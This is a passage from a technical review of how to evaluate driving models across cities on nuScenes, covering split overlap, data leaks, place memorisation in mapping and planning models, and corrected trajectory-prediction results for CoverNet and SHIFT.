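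Five metres is a narrow limit for mapping models, which draw the road up to 30 metres ahead and behind. Two cars 60 metres apart can therefore still have a piece of road in common. On the StreamMapNet split, about 11% of the area within 30 metres of the validation positions also lies within 30 metres of a training position, a higher figure than counting nearby cars gives. Lilja and colleagues tested whether this overlap matters by removing every validation and test sample within 60 metres of a training sample. The scores of four mapping models changed by at most half a point.

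In trajectory prediction, the distance should be measured from the vehicle whose path the model predicts, because that vehicle can be tens of metres from the recording car, perhaps on a street the recording car never entered.

Splitting by city leaves no overlap between Boston and Singapore, but the local model's training and test streets still need an overlap check because they are in the same city.

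### Reserve validation data

Researchers use validation data to choose settings and to decide when to stop training. In a zero-shot test, these data have to come from the source city. If that city is Boston, the version of a model that does best there may not be the one that would do best in Singapore. A developer with no local data would face the same problem, so any drop in performance it causes should count in the result.

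When Singapore is the source, one district can serve as the validation set. Training on One-North and Queenstown and validating on Holland Village sets aside just over a fifth of Singapore's keyframes and favours settings that carry over to a new district. Boston has only one mapped district, so the researcher must hold out parts of it. Lilja and colleagues note that Boston Seaport has industrial zones in the south and south-east, and commercial and residential zones in the north-west. The two areas differ in lane widths, numbers of lanes and pedestrian crossings, so the validation set should include streets from both.

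The Far Extrapolation folds have no separate test set, so a researcher who tunes a model on the held-out districts and then reports its score there has used the same data twice. Researchers can avoid this by taking the tuning data from the training districts.

Some researchers add the validation scenes to the training set once they have chosen the settings. On the same-city disjoint split, this raised the test mAP of MapTRv2, a widely used mapping model, from 26.2% to 28.7%. A comparison should therefore give the extra data to all of its models or to none.

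### Fix what the model may use from the target city

Published tests fall into four levels of access to the target city:

1. **No access.** The model uses nothing from the target city before the test and does not change during it. This is the zero-shot test.
2. **Unlabelled data before the test.** The model may train on images or lidar scans from the target city, but without human labels.
3. **Adaptation during the test.** The model arrives without target data and adjusts itself as the test recordings play.
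4. **Labelled fine-tuning.** The model trains further on target-city examples that include the correct answers.

Manas and colleagues allow no access to data from the test city in their tests across cities, apart from possible leaks. *xMUDA* allows unlabelled data and trains its models on labelled Boston keyframes and 9,665 unlabelled Singapore keyframes. The Singapore keyframes come from the official training scenes and the test set comes from the official validation scenes, so the two probably share many streets. A rule that allows unlabelled data should also specify which parts of the city the data may come from.

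*CityGen* describes its method as "zero-label", which is easy to confuse with zero-shot, but the method uses unlabelled data from the test city before the test. A vision-language model writes descriptions of Boston video, and an image generator uses them to redraw Singapore scenes in Boston's style. *PreSight* and NOMAD also use data from the test location beforehand. *PreSight* sets aside 82 scenes from its two test districts to build the visual memory, and NOMAD trains on the target city's map.

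What counts as a label depends on the task. A trajectory predictor takes the map of Singapore as an input, but an online mapping model has to predict the map, so for that model it is a label. A planner learns by copying the human driver's path, so the path is a label even if the recording has no bounding boxes. The 500 hours of American driving that Wayve used are therefore labelled data for its planner.

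Adaptation during the test needs the most careful rules. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) adjust a planner after each frame, using the model's uncertainty about the objects it detects and the distance between the car's current position and the one the planner had predicted. The method changes only about 0.1% of the model's parameters, and it keeps a change only if the changed model would have predicted the car's current position better. The model returns to its original state at the start of each nuScenes scene.

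Fang and colleagues use no future positions. But in a recording, the human driver determines where the car goes, so the planner keeps receiving recent parts of the same path that L2 error compares its plans with. A planner without access to the car's positions gets no such feedback. On a real drive, the car would follow its own plan, so its later position could match the plan perfectly even if the plan was for the wrong lane.

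The rules should also specify the order of the recordings and when the planner resets. Without resets, the planner would reach the last Singapore scene after adapting to hundreds of others.

Results from different levels of access should not share a ranking, because the ranking would mix a method's quality with the amount of information it had. Suppose method A has a minADE₅ of 2.5 metres in Singapore with no access to Singapore data, and method B has 2.4 metres after training on unlabelled Singapore recordings. B may be the better method, but A might reach 2.3 metres with the same recordings.

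*CityGen* raised a detector's mAP in Boston from 10.2% to 13.1% with images generated using Boston descriptions, but only to 11.2% with Singapore descriptions. Nearly two thirds of the gain therefore depended on information from Boston. A simpler image augmentation reached 11.4%, slightly better than *CityGen* without the Boston descriptions.

Comparing levels of access is still useful when the model stays the same. Fang and colleagues trained the planner SparseDrive on Boston alone and tested it in each Singapore district with and without adaptation, so the difference in results measures how much the extra access helps.

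### Check for leaks

Even with a clean split and a strict rule, data from the target city can reach the model through steps that few researchers consider training.

**Candidate paths.** CoverNet's fixed set of paths comes from grouping the real paths in the training data. Manas and colleagues use one set for all their models, whether trained on the full dataset or in one city, so it probably includes shapes from both cities. A predictor trained in Boston would then have Singapore's wide right turns among its options, even if it has learned to give them little probability. This could improve its minADE₅ more than its minADE₁.

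Researchers can check the size of the leak by rebuilding the set from source-city paths only and measuring the distance from every test path to the nearest candidate in each set. That distance is the lowest error any model could achieve on the path with that set. If the two sets give nearly the same distances, the leak is probably small. Otherwise the models need retraining with the source-only set.

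**Pretrained weights.** Most models start from weights trained by someone else. Qin and colleagues start from weights trained on ImageNet, a collection of general photographs, or from those of DD3D, a 3D object detector. General photographs are unlikely to teach a model much about Singapore's streets. Public weights for nuScenes models are a bigger problem because they were usually trained on the standard split, which includes labels from both cities. Fang and colleagues use such weights for their main experiments but retrain SparseDrive for the cross-city test. *CityGen* trains its planner for 40 epochs (passes through the data) in a standard first stage, but doesn't specify which city's scenes that stage used. If they included Boston, the planner was trained on labelled data from the target city.

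The researcher can check the system by listing every set of weights, including those of image generators and models that supply extra labels, and tracing each one to its training data. If a part's training data is unclear, they can retrain that part on data from the source city or start it from general-purpose weights.

Manas and colleagues use an automatic search to choose the learning rate and other settings, but do not say which city's data guided it. In the official validation set for prediction, 43% of the samples come from Singapore, so a search on the whole set would partly fit the settings to the target city. Repeating the search with only source-city validation data would show whether the chosen settings or the test score change. The effect may be small. Lilja and colleagues tried six combinations of learning rate and weight decay for MapTRv2 on their same-city disjoint split, and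 its mAP stayed between 26.5% and 27.2%.

**Early stopping.** Many researchers stop training when the validation score no longer improves, or keep the version of the model that scored best. If the validation data come from the target city, its labels have helped to choose the model. *xMUDA* reports the version that scored best on 2,770 labelled Singapore keyframes. When the model generates labels for its own further training, however, *xMUDA* uses the last version instead of the best one, so that no human labels from Singapore can influence the generated ones. It chooses the reported version of every method in the same way, so the comparison between methods is fairly even, but none of the scores is strictly free of Singapore labels.

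One check that takes almost no extra work is to report the test score of the model version that did best in the source city next to that of the last version. A researcher who has already selected a version using target-city data can add its score too, and the difference shows how much the target-city labels helped.

If a boundary between sets cuts through a scene, the same parked cars and weather can appear on both sides, and a moving car can leave the training set and enter the test set seconds later. A program can search for object identifiers that occur in more than one set and for prediction samples whose past or future crosses the boundary. If either search finds anything, the whole scene should go into a single set or be removed from the data.

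The researcher can catch many of these mistakes at once by making a copy of nuScenes without the target-city scenes or their metadata entries, then running every step on that copy, from building the candidate paths to choosing the final version. Any step that depends on the missing scenes will usually stop with an error. Downloaded weights and ready-made sets of paths will still load without an error, so those need checking by hand.

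## How familiar places inflate scores on the standard split

A published score on the standard split is the most convenient baseline for a cross-city test, but models trained on that split have trained on most of the streets in their test set. The difference between such a score and that of a model trained only in Boston and tested in Singapore therefore combines the drop from unfamiliar streets with the drop from an unfamiliar city. The drop from unfamiliar streets would appear even if the test streets were around the corner from the training streets, so it is not evidence about the effect of driving on the other side of the road.

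### How much new streets cost a mapping model

Online mapping researchers found this problem first. *StreamMapNet* (2023) compared areas and found that 85% of the ground in the standard validation set also appears in the training set. Lilja and colleagues, who had measured a location overlap of 79.4% for the validation set and 85.5% for the test set, retrained several mapping models on their same-city disjoint split and on their two Far Extrapolation folds, which hold out whole Singapore districts. MapTRv2's scores from cameras alone were:

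| Split | Validation mAP | Test mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.5% | 72.7% |
| Same-city disjoint | 26.7% | 26.2% |
| Far Extrapolation, fold A | 21.8% | – |
| Far Extrapolation, fold B | 20.9% | – |

The folds average 21.4%, which is 40 points below the standard validation score. Testing on new streets accounts for 35 points of that drop, even when the training data comes from the same districts. Moving to a new district accounts for at most about 5 points, some of which may come from differences between the test sets.

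The gap between validation and test scores also fits this explanation. On the standard split, MapTRv2 scores 11 points higher on the test set, which overlaps more with the training data. On the disjoint split, which has almost no overlap, the two scores differ by half a point.

Other models lost similar amounts, more than 35 points on average. Adding lidar did not help. MapTRv2 with cameras and lidar fell from 65.8% to 20.1%. On Argoverse 2, a dataset from six American cities, the camera version fell only from 65.3% to 55.2%. About 42% of the test samples in Argoverse 2 are close to a training sample, and its recordings cover about 17 square kilometres, compared with 5 for nuScenes. Lilja and colleagues concluded that nuScenes is too small for training current mapping models. Newer models have improved only slightly on the disjoint split. Zheng and colleagues reached 35.3% with cameras in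 October 2026.

Scores on the disjoint split may be lower simply because its test streets are harder. In *AerialFusionMapNet*, Lengerer, Pechinger and colleagues (2026) took one model trained on the standard split and, without retraining it, grouped its validation samples by how much of the mapped area the training data covered. The model scored 87.2% mAP on the 5,295 samples in mostly familiar areas, 62.8% on 441 mixed ones and 54.0% on 283 in mostly new areas. Its overall score was still 84.4% because so few samples came from new areas. When they retrained the model on Roddick and Cipolla's neighbourhood split, it scored 54.7%, almost the same as in the new areas.

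The model also receives aerial photographs, and each street's photograph is the same in training and testing, so the model probably benefits more from familiar places than a camera-only model would. The method is still useful for anyone who has only a published model and no budget to retrain it.

### Correct maps of hidden road

A mapping model that draws a road not visible in its input images has probably learned that location during training. Lilja and colleagues give an example from MapTR, the predecessor of MapTRv2, which uses images from a single moment. When trained on the standard split, MapTR correctly drew a side branch that was not visible in any of the six images and a lane divider hidden behind trucks and barriers. When trained on the disjoint split, it drew neither.

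A single example is weak evidence, because a model can sometimes infer a hidden line from the width of the road or the usual layout. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) measured the effect across thousands of samples from NAVSIM, a planning benchmark. The study used two planners that also draw a map, DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser (LTF). About 65% of the map area was outside the camera images or blocked from view.

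When DiffusionDrive was trained on NAVSIM's standard split, its road IoU was 0.66 on visible ground and 0.65 on hidden ground. Its lane centre lines scored slightly higher on hidden ground, at 0.35 compared with 0.32. After training on other streets, its road IoU was 0.54 on visible ground and 0.48 on hidden ground. Inferring hidden road from visible road should work about as well in a new street as in a familiar one, so it cannot easily explain why the gap between visible and hidden ground grew.

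Errors in the human-drawn map are another clue that models memorize places. Poh and colleagues show a place where the map omits a drivable area. The retrained planners predict this area, but the planners trained on the standard split leave it out, as the map does. *CAMAv2* (2024), which presents a method for labelling road features, notes that the nuScenes map does not always match what the cameras recorded. It argues that such mismatches push a model towards memorizing the map, because the model can no longer work out from the images the answer that training rewards.

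### Design choices that mostly help memory

The standard split inflates some scores more than others, which makes the inflation a bigger problem than if it were uniform. The mapping models ranked largely the same on the disjoint split, but several conclusions about how to build and train them changed.

The effect is clearest when researchers add training data from the same streets. nuScenes records the car's position between keyframes too, so researchers can take map labels for about four times as many moments. Lilja and colleagues trained MapTRv2 on this denser data with a similar number of training steps. Its mAP rose by up to 24.9 points on the standard split but by at most 0.7 on the disjoint one, so the extra pictures helped the model almost only on streets it had already seen.

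Removing training data leads to the same conclusion. In *Failure Modes for Deep Learning–Based Online Mapping* (CVPR 2026), Hubbertz, Han and Meisen grouped training samples with nearly identical road layouts and kept one from each group. When this left only 20 to 23% of the samples, MapTRv2's mAP fell by a relative 21% on the standard split but only 5% on the disjoint one. Milder grouping, which kept 59% of the disjoint training set, raised mAP on that split from 25.0% to 26.5%. That gain is small and did not appear on the StreamMapNet split, so it may be chance. The paper's supplement has the full figures.

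Some changes to the models also lost their benefit. Training MapTRv2 to also estimate depth had raised its mAP from 56.6% to 59.8% on the standard split, but Lilja and colleagues found no significant gain from it on new streets. They also compared methods for converting image features into a view from above. The original MapTR study had favoured GKT over BEVFormer, but on the disjoint split BEVFormer was slightly ahead, 20.6% to 19.0%.

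Zheng and colleagues found a change that lowers scores only on new streets. An earlier study had added an output that estimates how uncertain each predicted point is, and reported almost no drop in score on the standard split. On the disjoint split, the same addition lowered MapTRv2's score by 8.7 points and StreamMapNet's by 15.2.

A researcher who picks the model with the best standard-split score for a cross-city test may therefore pick the one that best memorized the training locations. If the same model were trained only on Boston and tested in Singapore, that memorization would no longer help, and the large drop in its score would look like a particular weakness with left-hand traffic.

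### Familiar places and familiar road shapes

A model may make errors on a new street because it was not trained on that place, because the road has an unfamiliar shape, or both. On the standard split, samples farther from the nearest training sample also tend to differ more in road layout, with a correlation of 0.72. A simple comparison of near and far samples therefore cannot separate the two causes.

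Hubbertz, Han and Meisen (2026), in *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping*, separated them with a measure based on the Fréchet distance. If a person walks along one line and a dog along the other, and neither turns back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that could join them the whole way. Unlike the Chamfer distance, it depends on the order of the points, so it is sensitive to a line's shape as well as its position.

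The measure works as follows:

1. Match the lane dividers, crossings and road boundaries in a test sample's true map to those in a training sample's map.
2. Average the Fréchet distances of the matched pairs, adding a fixed penalty for every element without a partner.
3. Repeat this for all training samples and keep the lowest result. A low value means that the model has trained on a very similar layout somewhere, perhaps in another part of the city.

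To measure the effect of place, Hubbertz and colleagues paired test samples within 5 metres of the training data with samples further away that had equally familiar layouts. For MapTRv2, the median Fréchet distance between predicted and true lines was 25% higher in the samples further away. For three other models, it was 24%, 33% and 57% higher. Since the layouts were equally familiar, this suggests that the models memorised particular places.

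Road shape also mattered. Among samples more than 5 metres from the training data, MapTRv2's median error grew by about 0.21 metres per metre of difference in layout on the standard split, and by about 0.10 metres on the disjoint split.

An increase of 25% is small compared with MapTRv2's full loss, since its median error more than doubles from 1.94 metres on the standard split to 4.07 metres on the disjoint one. Unfamiliar layouts may account for part of the remainder, because the average difference in layout between the training and validation sets rises from 8.3 to 14.7 metres. But the 25% figure probably also understates the effect of place, because the 5-metre limit counts a sample 10 metres further along the same street as far away. It is therefore still uncertain how much of the loss comes from place and how much from layout.

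In a Boston–Singapore test, the baseline score should exclude gains from memorizing the test streets, because those gains have nothing to do with the difference between the cities. Unfamiliar road shapes, such as Singapore's slip roads, are part of that difference, so the test should still measure their effect.

### From maps to planning

The mapping results do not show whether planners also benefit from familiar streets, because a wrong map does not necessarily lead to a bad plan. Poh and colleagues tested this on NAVSIM, whose recordings come from nuPlan and cover Boston, Singapore, Pittsburgh and Las Vegas.

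In NAVSIM, a planner receives data from one moment and outputs a path for the next 4 seconds. A simulator moves the car along this path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The PDM score (PDMS), which runs from 0 to 100, is

PDMS = no at-fault collision × staying on the drivable area × weighted average of time to collision, progress and comfort

A path that leaves the drivable area scores 0 however well it does otherwise, because the parts of the score are multiplied together. The human drivers' paths average 94.8.

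On NAVSIM's standard split, 89.6% of test samples are within 4 metres of a training sample. Poh and colleagues made a disjoint split that lowers this to 0.2% and keeps all four cities in every set. They trained four planners on each split. DiffusionDrive uses cameras and lidar, while LTF and DrivoR use only cameras. Ego-MLP uses only the car's own status and past path, so it cannot recognise a place.

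Both versions of each planner were then tested on the same 7,941 samples, which neither had trained on. The version from the standard split might still have trained on other drives through the same places. "Training drive" in the table means a drive in the standard training set that passed within 5 metres in the same direction.

| Planner | PDMS, standard training | PDMS, disjoint training | Loss | Loss where a training drive had passed | Loss elsewhere |
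|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| LTF | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Ego-MLP's loss of 1.5 points roughly shows how much the change of training data matters without any memory of places. The planners with sensors lost 3.4 to 6.1 points, almost all of it at places where a training drive had passed. Elsewhere, training on the standard split gave them no advantage. This pattern is stronger evidence that familiar places inflate scores than the overall losses are, because a generally worse training set should have hurt the planners everywhere.

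The pattern also holds within Singapore, where the extra loss at familiar places was 6.1 points for DiffusionDrive, 7.1 for LTF and 3.7 for DrivoR. In Boston, it was 5.3 points for DiffusionDrive, 7.6 for LTF and 1.2 for DrivoR, although the DrivoR figure is compatible with no effect.

LTF's negative loss is odd because it means the version trained on the disjoint split did better at unfamiliar places. The improvement occurs only in Singapore and depends on about ten drives by one vehicle. Poh and colleagues suspect it comes from the larger share of Singapore samples in the disjoint training set, 9.4% instead of 6.1%, but their direct test was inconclusive.

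Most of DiffusionDrive's drop in score came from complete failures. The share of samples on which it scored 0 rose from 5.4% to 10.6%, while its average on the rest fell by only 1.4 points. Nearly half of the total drop came from paths that left the road by more than half a metre.

In one Boston sample, the car crosses a wide junction without lane markings. Every training drive there took the same path across it, and DiffusionDrive and LTF followed that path after training on the standard split. After training on other streets, LTF turned right and drove out of the drivable area, and DiffusionDrive drifted left.

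Training on map labels does not cause the losses. They also occur in DrivoR, which has no mapping task, and they persisted when Poh and colleagues removed the mapping task from DiffusionDrive and LTF.

Scoring each version on its own split's test set, the usual way of comparing splits, would have hidden much of this inflation. When Poh and colleagues compared them this way, LTF lost only 0.3 points and Ego-MLP gained 2.3. The two test sets contain different mixes of cities and situations, and the disjoint one seems to have been easier in some respects. Scoring both versions on identical samples avoids this problem.

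Poh and colleagues also retrained SparseDrive on Lilja and colleagues' disjoint split of nuScenes. Its mapping mAP fell from 55.1% to 22.3%. Its average L2 error rose by a quarter, from 0.61 to 0.76 metres, while its average collision rate rose about tenfold, from 0.08% to 0.79%. The difference between these two increases is plausible for a benchmark on which planners can do well using only their own speed. These scores come from two different test sets, so they are weaker evidence than the NAVSIM comparison.

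### The dispute over Pittsburgh

Three months earlier, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) had concluded in *Driving on Memory* that memorized places were unlikely to explain planners' scores. Their main experiment replaced DrivoR's current camera input with stored information from earlier drives nearby. The planner still scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, compared with 93.7 with cameras. Information about a place, together with the car's own status, is thus nearly enough for a high score. But an ordinary planner could get that information from its cameras, so the experiment does not show that ordinary planners memorize it.

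Löwens and colleagues trained DrivoR without any Pittsburgh samples and then tested it in Pittsburgh. They used the second version of NAVSIM, whose first stage uses recorded sensor data and whose second stage uses computer-generated views from positions off the recorded path. The score, EPDMS, extends PDMS with further checks such as lane keeping, driving direction and traffic lights. Removing the Pittsburgh samples from training raised DrivoR's score from 39.0 to 42.7. In a similar test in the simulator benchmark Bench2Drive, removing two towns from the training data changed the driving score only from 61.0 to 61.2.

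Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh experiment with other planners and tested them on recorded data only:

| Planner | Score | With Pittsburgh in training | Without Pittsburgh |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | PDMS | 85.8 | 75.0 |
| LTF | PDMS | 79.4 | 68.8 |
| Ego-MLP | PDMS | 55.4 | 52.1 |
| DiffusionDrive | EPDMS, stage one | 68.3 | 48.9 |
| LTF | EPDMS, stage one | 62.3 | 46.4 |

DiffusionDrive and LTF lost about 11 PDMS points in Pittsburgh and less than one in the other cities. They lost even more on the recorded samples from the benchmark that Löwens and colleagues used, so the change from PDMS to EPDMS is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

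The remaining explanations are the planner and the generated views. Poh and colleagues did not run DrivoR without Pittsburgh, but it lost 3.4 points on their disjoint split, and in Pittsburgh it lost 9.1 points where a training drive had passed, so it probably does memorise places. The generated views may matter more. They start from positions the recording car never occupied, where a memorised path is less useful, and they may look different enough from real images to make a place harder to recognise.

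Chance could also play a part. LTF lost between 5.4 and 14.8 points in Pittsburgh, depending on the training run, and Löwens and colleagues give only one score for each version of DrivoR. The two teams may also have removed different samples. Löwens and colleagues report keeping about 80% of the training data, while Poh and colleagues report keeping 77,269 of 85,109 samples, or 91%.

Researchers could settle most of this by training DrivoR several times with Pittsburgh and several times without it, using the same list of removed samples, and reporting its scores on the recorded and generated views separately. If the scores fell only on the recorded views, both teams were right about the data they tested. If they fell on neither, the effect would depend on the planner. The same test would work for LTF but not for DiffusionDrive, because the generated views have no lidar.

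Holding out Pittsburgh is also too weak a test of memory for either side's argument, because it removes from training both the test streets and everything else typical of Pittsburgh. Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points even though it cannot recognise anything. The comparison between places with and without a training drive is better evidence, and it supports Poh and colleagues' result for recorded data. nuScenes consists of recorded data, so their result is the one to plan for here.

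### Does overlap matter for object detection?

Many researchers accept that overlap inflates mapping scores but see no problem for detection. Gao and Jiang (2025) write in *POLYMAP* that overlap does not affect detection or tracking, since different objects can appear on the same road at different times. Zheng and colleagues claim more cautiously that it matters less.

SparseDrive also detects objects, which allows a rough check. On the disjoint split, its detection mAP fell from 0.418 to 0.328, a relative drop of 22%, compared with 59% for mapping. Its nuScenes detection score fell from 0.525 to 0.444. This fits the cautious claim and makes the absolute one doubtful.

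SparseDrive's lower detection score on the disjoint split doesn't prove that familiar streets inflate detection scores. The two test sets contain different streets and objects, and the disjoint one may just be harder. SparseDrive also learns all its tasks together, so worse features for mapping could have harmed its detection. The score of a detector trained on its own might drop less.

There are good reasons to expect some effect, though. The ten nuScenes classes include traffic barriers and cones, which can stay in place for weeks, and parked cars may appear in several recordings from the same day. A detector trained on a street's background may also distinguish objects from it more easily.

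A fair test would follow the NAVSIM comparison by scoring both versions of a detector on keyframes that neither had trained on. The standard validation set has 6,019 keyframes, and the disjoint split keeps about 30% of all keyframes out of training. If the two splits are roughly independent, about 1,800 keyframes would be available for the test. Until someone runs it, a detection baseline for a cross-city comparison should also be measured on streets absent from the training data.

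### Report three splits together

A cross-city study should test the same model on the standard split, the same-city disjoint split and the city split, and report separate scores for Boston and Singapore. The drop from the standard score to the disjoint score estimates the loss from new streets, and the further drop to the city score estimates the loss from a new city. Suppose a mapping model scores 60% in Singapore on the standard split, 27% on the disjoint split and 20% after training only in Boston. New streets would then account for 33 of the 40 points lost, and the new city for 7.

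The reliability of these subtractions depends on how closely the tests match. Ideally, all three versions train on the same number of samples and are tested on the same Singapore keyframes. Where that is impossible, the same-target gap is the safer measure of how much performance drops because the city is new.

Some studies already report results on both a non-overlapping split and the standard one. *ReSMap* (2026), which adds satellite images to online mapping, includes the standard split for comparison with earlier work and reaches 84.9% mAP on it. Poh and colleagues recommend the same practice for NAVSIM.

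The standard score is also useful for a taxi service that never leaves one district, because a test on familiar streets is realistic there and the service can benefit from a model that remembers them. The service should still compare the model with a stored map of the district, which provides the same information in a form that people can check and correct.

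## Running the test on trajectory predictors

Trajectory prediction is a good task for measuring the same-target gap because the input contains nothing about how the two cities look. The most complete published example comes from Manas and colleagues, who trained several predictors in each city and tested each one in both. Their own model is SHIFT (Spectral Heteroscedastic Informed Forecasting for Trajectories). Schlauch, Wirth and Klein (2024) ran the same four-way test a year earlier in *Informed Spectral Normalized Gaussian Processes for Trajectory Prediction*, and some of the baselines for SHIFT come from that paper.

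### CoverNet chooses from 415 paths

All of these models build on CoverNet, which Phan-Minh, Grigore and colleagues (2019) developed at nuTonomy. CoverNet has a fixed list of possible paths and gives each one a probability.

CoverNet's input is a drawing of the scene from above. A program colours in the drivable area, crossings and walkways, adds vehicles and pedestrians as boxes, and marks their earlier positions with fainter boxes. It then rotates the drawing so the vehicle whose path is being predicted faces up. In the original version, the drawing reaches 40 metres ahead, 10 metres behind and 25 metres to each side. An image network condenses the drawing into a list of numbers, and CoverNet adds the vehicle's speed, acceleration and turning rate. A final layer converts the combined list into probabilities.

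SHIFT's drawing also shows lanes, stop lines and one second of past movement. Manas and colleagues don't say whether it shows the direction of each lane, so anyone repeating the test should check the drawings for this first.

The paths on the list come from real driving. Phan-Minh and colleagues took 20,000 paths from the training data and looked for a small set that covers them all, meaning that each of the 20,000 stays within a chosen distance of some path in the set at every moment. Finding the smallest such set would take too long, so their program repeatedly picks the path that covers the most paths not yet covered. With a distance of 4 metres, the resulting set for nuScenes has 415 paths.

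Phan-Minh and colleagues got a list of 415 paths from the standard training scenes, which include both cities. Both later studies also use 415 paths, but a list built from Boston alone would probably have a different length. This strengthens the suspicion that the list leaks path shapes from one city to the other.

### What SHIFT adds

SHIFT changes CoverNet's final layer and the way the model trains.

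An ordinary network can be very confident about a scene unlike anything in its training data, because its inner layers may turn it into almost the same numbers as a familiar scene. SHIFT reduces this risk with spectral normalization, which limits how strongly each layer can stretch its input and, in this type of network, helps keep the numbers for different scenes apart. SHIFT also replaces the final layer with a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows as a scene's numbers get further from those of the training scenes. A model with these two parts is called a spectral-normalized Gaussian process (SNGP).

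SHIFT adds a second kind of uncertainty, called aleatoric, which depends on the situation and comes from the unpredictability of the drivers. At a junction where some drivers turn and others go straight, a model's predictions may remain uncertain even after training on thousands of similar junctions. The first kind, epistemic uncertainty, comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. In a new city, a useful model should output higher epistemic uncertainty.

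Training has two stages:

1. A language model, Llama 3.3, turns written traffic rules into short programs, and people check them. The programs label each of the 415 paths as allowed or forbidden in each training scene, and the predictor learns to reproduce these labels.
2. The predictor then learns from the paths that vehicles really took, with a penalty for moving too far from what it learned in the first stage.

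For the final layer, the second stage minimizes

−log p(y | x) + (λ / 2) × (θ − θ₀)ᵀ P (θ − θ₀)

where y is the candidate closest to the real path, θ stands for the layer's weights and θ₀ for their values after the first stage. P makes it expensive to change the weights that the first stage determined precisely, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The rules therefore act as a prior, a starting belief that the driving data can override. This suits traffic rules, since drivers sometimes break them.

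The rules are to stay on the drivable area, stop at red lights, respect the right of way and let pedestrians cross. None of them specifies which side of the road to drive on, so SHIFT's advantage in a new city cannot come from a rule about keeping left or right. On the standard split, SHIFT keeps most of its advantage without the rules. The SNGP without rules has a minADE₁ of 4.53 metres there, SHIFT without rules has 4.22, and SHIFT with all the rules has 4.15. Manas and colleagues did not repeat this comparison across cities.

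### Scoring the probabilities

minADE and minFDE use only a few of the most probable paths. Three other scores assess the probabilities themselves, and lower is better for each.

**Negative log-likelihood (NLL)** is the average, over all samples, of −log of the probability the model assigned to the correct candidate, which is the one closest to the true path. A probability of 4% gives 3.22, and spreading the probability evenly over 415 paths gives 6.03. NLL penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the correct candidate got only 0.1%, the score for that sample is 6.91.

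**Expected calibration error (ECE)** compares how sure the model is with how often it is right. It sorts the predictions into groups by confidence and calculates

ECE = Σ (share of samples in the group) × |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|

Suppose a model gives its first choice a probability of 40% in 600 of 1,000 samples, and that choice is correct in 30% of them. In the other 400, the model gives its first choice a probability of 10%, and that choice is correct 10% of the time. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

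**Rank** is the position of the correct path when the model sorts all 415 candidates by probability. It depends only on their order, so a model could become far too confident without its rank changing. Manas and colleagues nevertheless count rank as a measure of calibration.

### The results in both cities

Each model was trained five times on Boston data and five times on Singapore data, and each trained version was tested in both cities. The training samples come from each city's official training scenes, and the test samples from its official validation scenes. The table gives the average minADE₁ in metres. Each gap is the error of the model trained in the other city minus the error of the model trained locally.

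| Model | Boston test, trained in Boston | Boston test, trained in Singapore | Gap in Boston | Singapore test, trained in Singapore | Singapore test, trained in Boston | Gap in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoverNet | 5.02 | 5.83 | 0.81 | 5.33 | 5.69 | 0.36 |
| CoverNet, pretrained on the drivable-area rule | 4.78 | 6.65 | 1.87 | 5.47 | 5.63 | 0.16 |
| SNGP, no rules | 4.62 | 5.38 | 0.76 | 4.48 | 4.94 | 0.46 |
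| SNGP, drivable-area rule | 4.50 | 5.36 | 0.86 | 4.43 | 4.82 | 0.39 |
| SNGP, all rules | 4.39 | 5.17 | 0.78 | 4.35 | 4.65 | 0.30 |
| SHIFT, all rules | 4.27 | 4.97 | 0.70 | 4.28 | 4.48 | 0.20 |

The first four rows come from Schlauch and colleagues and the last two from Manas and colleagues. Across training runs, the standard deviations of the scores are 0.02 to 0.15 metres for the SNGP and SHIFT models and up to 0.40 metres for plain CoverNet. These figures reflect only randomness in training, not the choice of test scenes.

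The published record needs correcting for the fourth row. Manas and colleagues list the scores 4.50, 5.36, 4.43 and 4.82 as those of an SNGP "without rules", but they belong to the SNGP that Schlauch and colleagues trained with the drivable-area rule. The other distance scores match as well. The model without rules did slightly worse in all four tests. Manas and colleagues also give the mislabelled baseline a likelihood of 3.31 and a rank of 13.64 for both home tests. Those are the Singapore figures, and the Boston figures should be 3.26 and 12.97.

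The results on the standard split contain another copying error. They list the rank of GVCL-Det, an older rule-informed model, as 14.88, which is its accuracy in per cent. Its actual rank was 11.85, the same as one version of SHIFT and slightly worse than the other version's 11.52.

With the correct labels, SHIFT narrows the cross-city gap by less. Compared with the mislabelled row, it reduces the gap in Boston from 0.86 metres (19.1% of the local model's error) to 0.70 metres (16.4%). Compared with the SNGP that had no rules, it reduces the gap only from 0.76 metres (16.5%) to 0.70. SHIFT is more accurate than this simpler model in Boston whichever city it trained in, but a lack of Boston data raises both models' errors by about the same percentage.

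In Singapore, the gap does shrink, from 0.46 metres (10.3%) without rules to 0.39 metres (8.8%) with the drivable-area rule and 0.20 metres (4.7%) with SHIFT.

All these gaps may be larger than the effect of an unfamiliar city alone, because only the local models had trained on many of the test streets. A test within one city, with no streets shared between the training and test sets, would show whether familiar streets help a predictor as much as they help mapping models and planners.

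### Home and away, or two models in one city

The most obvious way to measure a drop is to compare one model's scores in the city where it was trained with its scores in the other city. This can give a very different result from the same-target gap.

CoverNet with pretraining on the drivable-area rule is the clearest example. The version trained in Boston has an error of 4.78 metres in Boston and 5.63 in Singapore, so the move appears to add 0.85 metres of error. But the version trained in Singapore has an error of 5.47 metres there, so local training would have reduced the error by only 0.16 metres. Most of the 0.85-metre increase occurs because this type of model does worse in Singapore even with local data.

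The opposite happens in Boston. The Singapore version's error rises by 1.18 metres, from 5.47 in Singapore to 6.65 in Boston. A model trained on Boston data has an error of 4.78 there, so the lack of local data adds 1.87 metres.

For SHIFT, the choice between home-and-away increases and same-target gaps barely matters, because its two home scores are almost equal. The increases are 0.21 and 0.69 metres, and the gaps are 0.20 and 0.70 metres.

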